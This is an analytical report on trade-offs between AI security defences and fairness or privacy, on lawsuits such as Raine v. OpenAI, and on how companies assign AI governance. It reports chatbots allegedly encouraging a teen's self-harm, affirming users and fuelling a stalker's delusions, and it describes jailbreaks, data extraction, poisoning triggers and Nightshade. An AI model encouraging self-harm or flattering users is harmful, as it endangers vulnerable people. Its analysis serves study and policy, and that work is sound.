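Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer to every input within a certain distance of a training example. In a model that scores loan applications, this is harder for applications close to the cutoff for approval. Suppose that rewording an application can move its score by up to 5 points. If 10% of group A and 30% of group B score within 5 points of the cutoff, an attacker could change the decision for three times as large a share of group B. Training can move the cutoff or spread the scores out, but if good and bad borrowers in group B have very similar applications, it can do little to separate their scores.

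The studies in the 2023 review found that adversarial training widened differences in accuracy between classes. Rare classes got less protection, and the differences grew when developers trained against larger alterations. Using more data or a bigger model didn't help. These results are now dated, and they concern classes more than groups of people. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) also cites work that found growing differences between demographic groups. One explanation it reports is that adversarial training pushes the model's decision boundary away from the training records, while fairness training pulls it closer.

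There is newer evidence from language models. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, took six small models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and applied two defences to each in sequence. They tested 144 ordered pairs. To measure fairness, they checked how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that reversed the stereotype, with 50% as the ideal. They then calculated how much of the first defence's benefit the second one undid:

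share undone = (risk after both − risk after the first) / (risk at the start − risk after the first)

For example, suppose a model prefers the stereotype 65% of the time, fairness training reduces this to 55%, and a later defence raises it to 60%. The defence has undone half the gain. A negative result would mean the defence made the model fairer still.

The table summarises the 48 cases in which fairness training came first. Preference training teaches a model to choose safe replies over unsafe ones, and unlearning makes it forget chosen information. NPO and RMU are two unlearning methods.

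| Later defence | Runs in which fairness worsened | Largest share of gain undone | Largest further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 12 of 12 | 72% | none |
| Preference training | 5 of 12 | 40% | 44% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 7 of 12 | 31% | 40% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 6 of 12 | 39% | 89% |

Adversarial training undid about half of the fairness gain on average, and at least 19% every time. The other defences had mixed effects, so the loss probably wasn't caused by further training in general. Order also mattered, because fairness training done after adversarial training weakened the model's resistance to harmful requests in only 6 of 12 runs, undoing at most 42% of the earlier gain.

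This is the best evidence here that a security measure can damage fairness in a language model, but Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once and used only one kind of adversarial training. The change may also be small in absolute terms, because it is a large share of a small gain. They measured a preference for stereotyped sentences, which is very different from an unfair decision such as refusing someone a loan.

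### How differential privacy can cost small groups accuracy

Both of the bank's teams might want differential privacy, since it protects borrowers and makes the model a poorer target for data thieves. The formal definition compares two sets of training data, x and y, that differ in one person's record:

Pr[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) in S] + δ

M is the training procedure, S is any set of models it might produce, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. Leaving δ aside, one person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1, and about 148 times as likely if ε is 5.

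Developers usually meet this condition by changing how the model learns. For each record, the training software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the model's error on that record. Records that the model gets badly wrong tend to have large gradients. To stop any one person from having too much influence, the software shortens, or clips, each gradient that exceeds a limit C:

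g becomes g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient and ‖g‖ is its size. Suppose a batch has 90 majority records with gradients of size 1 and 10 minority records with gradients of size 4. The minority supplies 40 of the total 130, or 31%. If the clipping threshold C is 1, the majority's gradients stay the same, but the software multiplies each minority gradient by 1/4. The minority now supplies 10 of 100, or 10%. Its gradients were larger because the model was still making large errors on its records, and clipping removes the extra influence that would help correct them.

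This example covers only the sizes of the gradients, not their directions. Suppose all the majority's gradients point east and all the minority's point north. The combined adjustment points about 24 degrees north of east before clipping, but only about 6 degrees north of east afterwards. Clipping therefore changes the direction of the adjustment as well as reducing its size. Esipova and colleagues, in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022), identified this change of direction as the main cause of the unequal effect.

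The example also leaves out the random noise that the software adds to the total after clipping to make any one person's contribution harder to detect. If the noise has a typical size of 5, it is half as large as the minority's remaining push of 10 but only about 6% of the majority's 90. The bank could raise C to clip less, but it would then have to add more noise to keep the same privacy, so clipping more can sometimes help. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) reports experiments in which a smaller C delayed the accuracy gap caused by noise. Real gradients also vary within each group and shrink as the model learns.

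Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first showed that differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. In one experiment, they trained a model to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With it, the model still recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s. Clipping gradients without adding noise reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found larger losses for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, both scarce in the training data.

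Later work showed that large groups can also lose accuracy if their records are more varied and produce larger gradients. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, proposed adjusting the clipping for each group, which requires the developer to know who belongs to which group. In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy, which was to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, specifically for differential privacy. They thought the unfairness arose mainly because developers reused settings that suited ordinary training, and that it might disappear with this change.

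In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested that suggestion on data about income, law exams, rearrests, employment, faces and digits, trying up to 384 combinations of settings. Better settings often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness, but they did not reliably remove the unequal effect. Trying many settings also weakens privacy, because each trial reveals a little more about the training data.

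Demelius and colleagues found that measures of fairness can give conflicting results. Suppose differential privacy causes the bank to wrongly refuse 10 more and wrongly approve 10 more of 100 minority applicants. Their approval rate stays the same, so the approval gap doesn't change, but their error rate rises by 20 percentage points. An ethics team that watched only the approval gap would miss the extra errors.

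Much less is known about language models. In May 2026 only one public language model, VaultGemma, had gone through its whole initial training with differential privacy, according to *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026). VaultGemma has a billion parameters and an ε of 2. On a test of whether models link occupations with a particular sex, it showed less bias than a similar model of the same size without differential privacy, preferring the stereotype 50.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the other model.

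That advantage did not reliably appear in the text the models wrote. On one test, the gap in tone between passages about men and passages about women was 2.15 points for VaultGemma and 0.40 for the comparison model of the same size. When Tenorio and colleagues asked the models to judge German credit applicants, all of them did little better than guessing, so the results are not useful evidence about lending. The comparison models came from a different generation or were twice as large, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with privacy.

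### What explanations give away

Explaining a model's decisions can make the model easier to copy. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose debts exceed a secret limit between £0 and £51,200. Someone who sees only approvals and refusals can find the limit to within £100 in nine attempts, by halving the remaining range each time. If the bank tells a refused applicant, "We would have approved you if your debts had been £3,000 lower", the applicant can find the limit in one attempt by subtracting £3,000 from their debts. A real model weighs many details, but the same kind of explanation still reveals a point on the boundary between approval and refusal. According to Duddu and colleagues' review, attackers who use such explanations can copy a model accurately with fewer attempts than attackers who see only its decisions.

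Other kinds of explanation put borrowers at risk. Some list how much each detail counted towards a decision, and these lists can differ enough between people inside and outside the training data to reveal who was in it. Others show the past cases that most influenced the decision, so a bank that used them would disclose one customer's records to another.

Duddu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell from a model's explanations alone whether women made up 50% or 10% of its training data. Guessing would be right half the time. When the model used 15 details per person, the attack was right 65% to 81% of the time, depending on the type of explanation. With 35 details, this fell to between 50% and 60%. The models had learned their training data almost perfectly, so one that generalised better might reveal less.

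None of this justifies leaving refused applicants without explanations. An applicant needs only one explanation, while someone copying the model needs many, so the bank could limit explanations to people who prove their identity and make genuine applications. It could also add noise to the explanations, but that makes them less useful. Explanations can also mislead the bank's own ethics team, because an attacker who poisons a model can make it produce innocent-looking explanations for discriminatory decisions.

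### Fairness measures that reveal more about people

Fairness measures can also affect security. To be as accurate for a small group as for everyone else, a model may have to memorise some of that group's records. The 2023 review cites research in which fairness training made it easier to discover whose records were in the training data, so the people it was meant to help could be the most exposed. Fairness training can also hide people's race or sex, because the model's outputs differ less between groups. However, an attacker who knows exactly how the model was trained may get round this.

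*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 defended language models with their undefended versions on fairness, privacy and "safety", which covered toxic text, help with wrongdoing and needless refusals. Of 166 comparisons, 83 showed a significant increase in a risk the defence wasn't designed to address, 45 showed a significant decrease, and 38 were unclear.

Fairness measures were particularly harmful to privacy. Privacy risk rose in 14 of 17 comparisons on models that the team had defended itself, and fell in 2. Privacy measures had a more even effect on fairness, raising fairness risk in 5 of 15 comparisons and lowering it in 6. Two versions of Mistral that other researchers had trained to be less biased were 33% and 40% more likely to reveal real email addresses from a collection of company emails. These increases are relative, so a rise from 3% to 4% would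 count as 33%.

Some tests could miss the damage. One version of Mistral, trained to refuse harmful requests, showed no change when the researchers asked it directly for private information. When they used a data extraction attack instead, it leaked 60% more than the original. The bank's ethics team could therefore ask its chatbot for a customer's details, receive a refusal and wrongly conclude that the details were safe. The team would need the security team's attack methods to detect the leak.

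Meng and colleagues also checked whether any extra training would have had the same effect. They picked four cases in which a risk had risen, and gave the original models a similar amount of training on school mathematics problems. The risk fell in two cases and rose by less than half as much in the other two. So the defences themselves probably caused much of the increase in risk, at least in these four cases.

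### Defences that work together

The 45 decreases show that the aims of security and ethics can support each other. In the models that the team itself defended, training against harmful output reduced fairness risks in 8 comparisons and increased them in 2. Differential privacy limits the influence of unusual records, so it can also weaken a poisoning attack, depending on the settings.

Developers can write both security and ethical aims into the training procedure, for example by giving minority records more weight during adversarial training. This often reduces accuracy, and it requires expertise that many organisations lack. Developers can instead choose existing defences that don't interfere with each other. A common rule of thumb is to apply one to the data, one during training and one to the finished model.

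Duddu and colleagues found that rule unreliable and proposed a better one, called Def\Con. For two defences at the same stage, Def\Con predicts a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because it may overwrite the earlier one. For defences at different stages, it predicts a conflict when the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, if a watermark uses a hidden trigger, a later clean-up against poisoning may erase the trigger.

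They checked Def\Con against eight combinations of defences from earlier research and 30 that they tested themselves on pictures of clothes and faces. They scored it by averaging its success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs. Def\Con scored 90% on the earlier combinations and 86% on the new ones, after adjusting the defences' settings had resolved one conflict. The rule of thumb scored 40% and 36%.

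Some combinations worked well for both aims. On the face pictures, the researchers combined fairness training with pruning, which removes parts of a model that respond to an attacker's hidden trigger. The gap in error rates between men and women fell from 28 points to about 3, and the trigger's success rate fell from almost 100% to 20%. But the model's accuracy dropped from 80% to 67%. Def\Con counts this as a success because both defences still worked, but a bank might find the model too inaccurate to use.

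In both of its remaining errors on the new combinations, Def\Con wrongly predicted that the defences would work together. In one, pruning removed the protection that adversarial training had given the face model, and its accuracy under attack fell from 37% to zero. Duddu and colleagues also left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training. These include fairness training with adversarial training and fairness training with differential privacy, the combinations that would matter most to the bank.

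Two newer methods try to repair conflicts as they arise. In 2025, Meng and colleagues found parts of a model that affected two risks in opposite ways and froze them while training the defence. In five cases, this offset between 35% and 196% of the unwanted increase in risk, so in the best case the risk fell below its starting level. Their 2026 method penalises changes that would reverse an earlier defence, and it reduced the losses in all six cases they tried. They chose cases that showed conflicts, so it isn't clear how well either method would work more widely.

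### How large are the effects in deployed systems?

None of these experiments followed a system that was making decisions about customers, patients or job applicants. The language models were small by 2026 standards. The 2025 tests deliberately left out the filters that many companies put around a model, which might catch some leaks. The experiments show that side effects are common in the laboratory, but the bank can't use them to estimate, even roughly, how many extra wrong refusals to expect each year.

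The 2025 researchers ran each model five times with different random choices of words. Statistically significant results from those runs can show that two particular models differ, but not that the same defence would cause the difference again in a newly trained model.

The bank could find out more by training its loan model several times with and without a defence, and giving some undefended versions the same amount of extra training. It would then test every version on the same applications and record how wrong refusals, wrong approvals and leaked information change for each group. *Amulet* (2025), a free software library, has ready-made attacks, defences and measures for such tests.

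Such tests are less precise for small groups. If the bank has 500 test applications from a minority group and the model gets 10% of them wrong, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. To narrow it to 1 point, the bank would need about 3,500 applications. A modest harm to a small group could therefore go undetected for years, while the same harm to the majority would show up quickly.

Testing on past records also cannot show whether the people the bank refused would have repaid, because the bank only sees repayment from borrowers it approved. If a defence causes the model to refuse more good borrowers from one town, those mistakes will be missing from next year's data. To measure them, the bank could run both versions of the model side by side and approve a small random sample of the applicants whom either version would refuse. Some of those loans would not be repaid, but the bank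 would learn how many reliable borrowers it had been refusing because of the security measure.

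## Who counts as an attacker

A security team defending an AI system has to decide whose behaviour counts as an attack, and that decision can move responsibility from the company to the user. Suppose a customer with serious debts rewords a question until the bank's chatbot gives advice that its safeguards should have blocked, and the advice makes the debts worse. The security team might record a jailbreak that broke the terms of service, block the account and close the case. The ethics team might instead record a failure to protect a vulnerable customer, in which case the bank would owe the customer help and perhaps compensation.

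Some cases are easy to classify, such as Storm-2139, whose members allegedly stole access keys and sold hijacked image generators. A user who gets past a safeguard meant for their own protection is harder to classify, as is someone who attacks a system because it may be wronging them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025. It was the first such suit against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

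The parents claim wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that, because of how OpenAI designed it, ChatGPT encouraged their son to harm himself and systematically isolated him from the people close to him. They later added a claim that the company had deliberately weakened its safeguards. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that weakening them was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines for training the chatbot required it to refuse conversations about self-harm outright. By May 2024, the guidelines were that it "should not change or quit the conversation", although it must not encourage self-harm.

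That change fits Edelson's account, but OpenAI may have made it because a chatbot that ends the conversation could leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. The parents' case therefore depends partly on why OpenAI changed the guidelines and what it knew about the risks.

In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said he had bypassed its safeguards. It argued that, if anything could be called a cause, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm (quoted by Futurism). The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about risk factors dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

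Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025). Adam's parents also allege that ChatGPT showed him how to get past its safeguards. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to treat the bypass as something he did to its product.

The 100 referrals don't settle the dispute, because a chatbot can urge someone to get help many times and still give harmful replies in between. The complete conversations would show what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether a teenager who persists after a refusal is misusing the product or is the kind of person its safeguards should protect.

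The word "attacker" fits this second kind of user badly, because a safeguard against self-harm protects the person who may try to get past it. A stair gate likewise protects the toddler who may climb over it, and if the toddler does, parents would ask whether the gate was high enough.

### The case in December 2026

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine with eleven other cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported this step and the Raines had opposed it (Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, with no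 sign of a trial date.

A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Under those standards, a family can win by proving that a product was defective, even if its maker took care. The lawyers who asked for coordination say the defects include a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, and persistent attempts to keep the conversation going.

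All of these features can take effect without a jailbreak. In the newest of the 33 suits, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, introduced his 15-year-old son to dark philosophical ideas, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts. A defence based on circumvention may therefore matter a great deal in some suits and very little in others.

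### When a user's bypass breaks the causal link

Qi and colleagues suggest that a company that followed best practice might escape liability for a jailbreak on grounds of causation. To win damages, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company's conduct caused the harm, and a court might decide that the user's deliberate bypass broke the causal link. Qi and colleagues add that there is no settled best practice for defending language models against jailbreaks, so a company can argue that it did not breach any recognised standard. But the lack of a standard could also make it harder for the company to prove that it had followed best practice.

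This defence is weaker when the misuse was foreseeable. Under California's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer that blames misuse for all of the harm must prove that the misuse was too extraordinary for the manufacturer to have reasonably foreseen. A company that tests its chatbot for jailbreaks clearly expects users to attempt them. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines show that it expected conversations about self-harm, but they don't prove that it could have predicted how Adam's conversations would develop.

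Who counts as an attacker also depends on how strong the safeguard is. Suppose the bank's chatbot refuses to answer 1,000 customers, 200 of them rephrase the question, and 60 of those get the blocked answer. Few of the 60 would think of themselves as attackers, since people often rephrase a question when a machine seems to misunderstand it. Someone who runs software that tries 10,000 wordings is more clearly an attacker. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area between these cases, in which casual users try adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for fun.

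Courts can also divide the blame. If the indebted customer lost £10,000 and a court found the customer 30% responsible, the bank would pay £7,000. Even in law, "attacker or victim?" is a poor question, because one person can be partly at fault and still have a valid claim.

The rulings of 2025 and 2026 neither confirm nor refute Qi and colleagues' argument. In October 2024 a family sued Character.AI, another chatbot company, after a teenager's suicide. In 2025 a judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution's free speech protection covered the chatbot's output. The ruling came before any trial of the facts, so it shows only that such claims can survive an early challenge.

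In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a case against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that the case was too similar to one in a state court, so the ruling addressed that overlap, not who caused the deaths (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

Another order that month is more informative because it shows that a judge can treat a user as a danger to someone else and still require the company to act. A woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing. The order was temporary and was not a finding of liability.

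Foreseeability is also in dispute in a Florida case about a mass shooting at a university. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A lawyer quoted in an article on Crowell & Moring's website expects that courts and juries will have to draw the line between companies and their users, and says "this type of litigation has not been tested".

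### Evading face recognition

Some people have a respectable reason for deliberately making an AI system fail. A protester, for example, may fear that police will use cameras to identify everyone at a lawful demonstration. Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the lists it has stored. Suppose it reports a match at any distance below 1.0, and an ordinary photograph of the protester is at a distance of 0.6. If patterned glasses raise the distance to 1.2, the software finds no match.

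*Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, showed that printed glasses frames could prevent face recognition software from identifying the wearer, or make it mistake the wearer for a particular other person. The difference matters ethically because a protester who avoids a match only keeps their own identity private, while one who is mistaken for somebody else may lead the police to an innocent person.

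Under Tuovinen and Halunen's criteria, the protester counts as an intruder because the protester deliberately exploits a weakness in the AI part of the system. The criminals who deceived a Chinese tax authority's face recognition to issue fraudulent invoices did the same. The criteria cover what happened, but not whether the person was justified. The protester also meets the criterion of demonstrable harm only if a missed match hurts someone.

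Tuovinen and Halunen's comparison of ethics guides with companies' practice helps explain why people judge the two cases differently. If security means protecting the deployer's assets, both the protester and the criminals defeated it. But if the deployer owes security to the people its system affects, the criminals harmed those people, while the protester is one of them. The deployer can't easily claim to be protecting the protester by making sure they can't escape its cameras.

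### "Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning"

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) develop this objection in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. They argue that attacks and defences are political as well as technical, because they expand or limit what people can do, both those who deploy a system and those subject to it. A defence that makes face recognition harder to fool works against protesters as well as criminals. If a repressive government buys the improved system, the researchers who strengthened it may have helped suppress dissent.

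They make the same argument about attacks that extract information. Suppose a journalist sends the bank's loan model thousands of invented applications to find out whether it discriminates. To the security team, this could look exactly like a rival trying to copy the model. Blocking all such traffic protects the bank's property but also prevents an outsider from discovering an approval gap.

A privacy defence can also shield an organisation from scrutiny. A borrower who suspects that a bank trained its model on her record might run a membership test, which estimates whether a particular record was in the training data. If she thought there was a 50% chance that hers was, and the bank had used differential privacy with an ε of 1, the test could raise her estimate to at most about 73%, ignoring the small allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail. The defence would make her record safer from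 thieves, but it would also leave her with less evidence that the bank had used it without her consent.

These concerns don't justify leaving systems weak. Albert and colleagues look to efforts to address human rights abuses in the commercial spyware industry, where campaigners have pressed companies to consider who their customers are and how they will use the product. On that view, a company that sells robust face recognition should examine its buyers as carefully as its software.

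### Nightshade

Nightshade is a free program that lets artists poison their own pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago describe it in *Nightshade* (2024). The program might change a picture of a dog slightly, so that people still see a dog but an image generator's training software picks up features closer to those of a cat. If a company copies enough of these pictures from the web and trains on them, its model starts to produce cats when users ask for dogs.

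In the team's experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt one prompt in a version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The fairness attacks described earlier needed far more false data, up to half of the training set. Nightshade needs less because it targets one concept at a time, and only a small share of a model's training pictures show any given concept. The damage also spread to related words, and many such attacks together could make the model generally unreliable.

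Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a last defence against companies that ignore requests not to copy an artist's work. The artist doesn't break into anything, and the poison has no effect unless someone trains on the picture. The artist differs from the dishonest supplier who sells the bank false borrower records, because the supplier has promised accurate data and the artist has promised the company nothing. If the artist had sold the picture to the company for training, they would be in much the same position as the supplier.

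### The operator's reply

The operator of a face recognition system can answer that the system can't distinguish between good and bad motives for evading it. Glasses that hide a peaceful protester will also hide a man under a court order to stay away from his former wife. The operator can't build a system that fails only for people with good reasons to hide, so it has to design the system to resist all evasion and rely on the law to limit where and how the police may use it.

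An image company can similarly reply that poisoning gives worse pictures to customers who did nothing to the artist, who may include illustrators and small charities. It can also say that courts should decide whether its copying was lawful, since society would be hard to live in if everyone sabotaged whatever they considered unjust. Criminals can also learn from a published poisoning method.

These replies are reasonable where people have another way to object. They are weaker where the police scan a crowd without disclosing it, or where a company ignores artists' requests and a lawsuit would cost more than most artists earn. The operator's strongest point is that a grievance against an organisation doesn't justify harming bystanders.

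### Four questions in place of one label

The word "attacker" runs together four questions that can have different answers:

- Intent: what was the person trying to achieve?
- Authority: did the person have a right to do it, and did the operator have a right to do what the person was resisting?
- Foreseeability: could the maker or operator reasonably have expected it and prevented the harm?
- Harm: who was hurt?

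The second question has two parts because an organisation writes its own terms of service. Breaking them shows that the organisation objected to the conduct, but not that it was entitled to object.

| Case | Intent | Authority | Foreseeability | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | No reported aim of harming others | OpenAI says he broke its terms | Disputed | Adam and his family |
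| Protester who avoids a match | To stay anonymous | Depends on the law on masks and police cameras | High | Perhaps nobody; perhaps victims of a suspect who uses the same method |
| Criminals who fooled the tax authority | To obtain money | None | High | The public |
| Artist who uses Nightshade | To deter copying | Their own picture; the company's right to copy it is contested | High, since the program is public | The company and possibly its customers |

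In Raine, "attacker" is the wrong word given the answers on intent and harm, whatever a jury decides about the terms of service. The case should depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented. The tax criminals count as attackers on intent, authority and harm. Foreseeability still matters in their case, because a tax authority that ignored a known weakness would share responsibility for the loss, though this would not excuse the theft.

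The protester has a good defence if the demonstration is lawful and the glasses don't direct suspicion at anyone else. The artist's case is less clear. They have a right to alter their own work, but they intend to damage the model, which may also harm its customers. The defence is stronger if they first asked companies not to copy the picture and labelled it as poisoned, because a company that trained on it anyway would have knowingly taken the risk.

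The bank could put these four questions in its incident record instead of a single box marked "attack". The record would then show that the indebted customer wanted advice, broke one of the bank's own rules, did something the bank should have expected, and was the only one hurt. The security team would still repair the safeguard, but it would have no reason to close the case without calling the ethics team.

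### Facts and values

Evidence could settle several of these disagreements. OpenAI's internal records could show why it changed its guidelines and how often it had seen distressed users get past a refusal. Tests could measure how easily ordinary rephrasing defeats a safeguard. Police forces could publish how many of their matches led to correct arrests, how many were wrong, and how many suspects escaped by disguising their faces. Researchers could examine whether Nightshade has damaged any commercial model, and whether companies that encountered poisoned pictures stopped copying pictures or just filtered out the poisoned ones.

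Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a stricter safeguard would protect 10 vulnerable users a year but block 100,000 harmless conversations, some with people who wanted to talk about grief. Measurements cannot determine whether that trade-off is justified, or how much a company may restrict adults to protect teenagers. They also cannot determine how much unsolved crime to accept so that people can walk through a city unidentified, or whether an artist may damage a product that others rely on. A security team can supply the failure rates for such decisions, but its training gives it no special authority to make them.

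## How companies divide responsibility

It isn't always clear who in a company makes decisions about AI security and ethics. Having separate teams for each may be sensible, since the two jobs require different skills. The split may also be accidental, with each department taking on whatever AI problems reached it as the company grew. Surveys show who is formally in charge, and interviews better show how the work is done in practice.

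### What security chiefs reported

In October 2026, IANS, which sells research and advice to security departments, and Artico Search, an executive recruiter, published a survey on how companies organise security. Some questions were about AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks by which a company controls its use of AI. Only CISOs answered these questions, 514 in all, according to *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026). Between 15% and 19% of them, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance.

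| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable | CIO accountable | Full-time head of AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | 9% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | 18% |

At the largest companies, the accountable person was most often a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%). Only about three fewer of the 73 respondents named the chief information officer (CIO), who runs a company's technology.

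The job of "head of AI security" is spreading quickly. Among the largest companies, 65% have somebody in the post, including 47% that combine it with another leadership role. Among the smallest, the total is 44%, nearly all of them in combined roles. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives a figure of 9% for mid-sized companies, which probably counts only full-time posts, since its figure for the smallest companies does. Board committees on AI ethics or responsible AI are rarer. They are fully in place at 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others, and between 43% and 48% of companies have no plans for one.

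Both publishers gain if companies decide they need more senior security staff. IANS has also taken a side, writing in *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) that "The AI mission belongs to the CISO". Still, the results are unflattering to its customers, because the CISO was accountable at only about 18% of companies across all three groups.

The survey also excluded companies without a CISO. Deloitte found that 49% of the organisations in its 2026 survey had one, up from 31% in 2023. More importantly, IANS and Artico asked about AI governance as a whole, so their figures don't show who handles ethical risk. A company can make its CIO accountable for all of AI and still have security and ethics teams that never speak to each other. Naming an owner may not help much in an emergency either. Schellman, which sells audits, reports in *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) that most companies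 have a sense of who owns AI risk but few know what happens when something goes wrong.

### What privacy staff reported

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, asked a similar question in spring 2024 and got a very different answer. It published the results in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries responded. Respondents said the privacy department had the main responsibility for AI governance at 22% of organisations, legal and compliance at another 22%, IT at 17%, ethics and compliance at 6%, and security at 5%.

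So security staff report a larger role for security than privacy staff do. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI governance centre, admits in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that talking to privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". Talking to CISOs must do the same. But the surveys are two years apart, and one asked about departments while the other asked about executives, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

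Neither survey set out to sample ethics teams, which is a serious gap here. The best evidence about those teams comes from interviews.

### Division of labour or inheritance?

Many departments seem to have inherited AI governance. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department was the first to notice, in 2018, that newer AI might cause legal problems. It told management and ended up in charge of AI governance. IBM gave the role to its Chief Privacy Office, which later became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Sentinella and colleagues describe both cases and find no agreed best practice for where such a team should sit. By 2025–26, 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance duties, according to IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*.

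Security teams have had a similar experience. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), which draws on a separate survey of 113 CISOs, says that companies adopted AI before they had rules for it, leaving security teams "responsible for decisions they didn't make".

Yet some of the separation is deliberate. Randstad has an AI steering committee and a separate advisory board on data ethics because it thinks each body can then concentrate on its own task and decide faster. Company size also matters. Organisations that put an ethics and compliance department in charge of AI governance had 43,460 employees on average, compared with 24,565 for the whole sample. A large company can afford specialists, while in a small one the CISO may be the only person available.

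In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* (2026), Great Gu, who heads information security in China for the health company Haleon, writes that lawyers understand liability, privacy staff understand people's rights, security staff understand controls, and data teams know where data came from. If a privacy team decides that a chatbot should have access only to the personal data it needs, security and technology staff have to work out which documents the chatbot can search and which fields to hide. Gu concludes that AI questions belong to no single department and that the main value of the chief information security officer (CISO) is in connecting departments.

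Having specialists therefore looks like a sensible choice, but their reporting lines, and whether they have any routine for contacting each other, seem to be inherited rather than chosen. Forrester's *From Sedimentary To Strategic* similarly criticises security leaders for spending heavily on technology while neglecting the design of their own departments, though Forrester sells advice on such things. However, only 15% of respondents to the IAPP survey complained that their AI governance team was isolated from others, while 49% complained that people in their organisation didn't understand AI.

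### Separate bosses and borrowed budgets

In the IAPP survey, the most senior person working on AI governance reported to the CISO at 29% of organisations where a security department was in charge of it. Where ethics and compliance was in charge, only 3% reported to the CISO, while 26% reported to the head of legal and another 26% to the chief compliance officer. Both groups are small, with at most about 40 respondents each, but the difference is unsurprising. With separate reporting lines, the chief executive may be the first person with authority over both teams when they disagree.

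Handing work from one department to another also causes problems. *Privy* (2025), a paper about a tool for assessing privacy risks, cites research in which engineers carried out decisions made by legal or compliance staff. The engineers had little part in working out what privacy should mean for the product, and sometimes had to redo their work.

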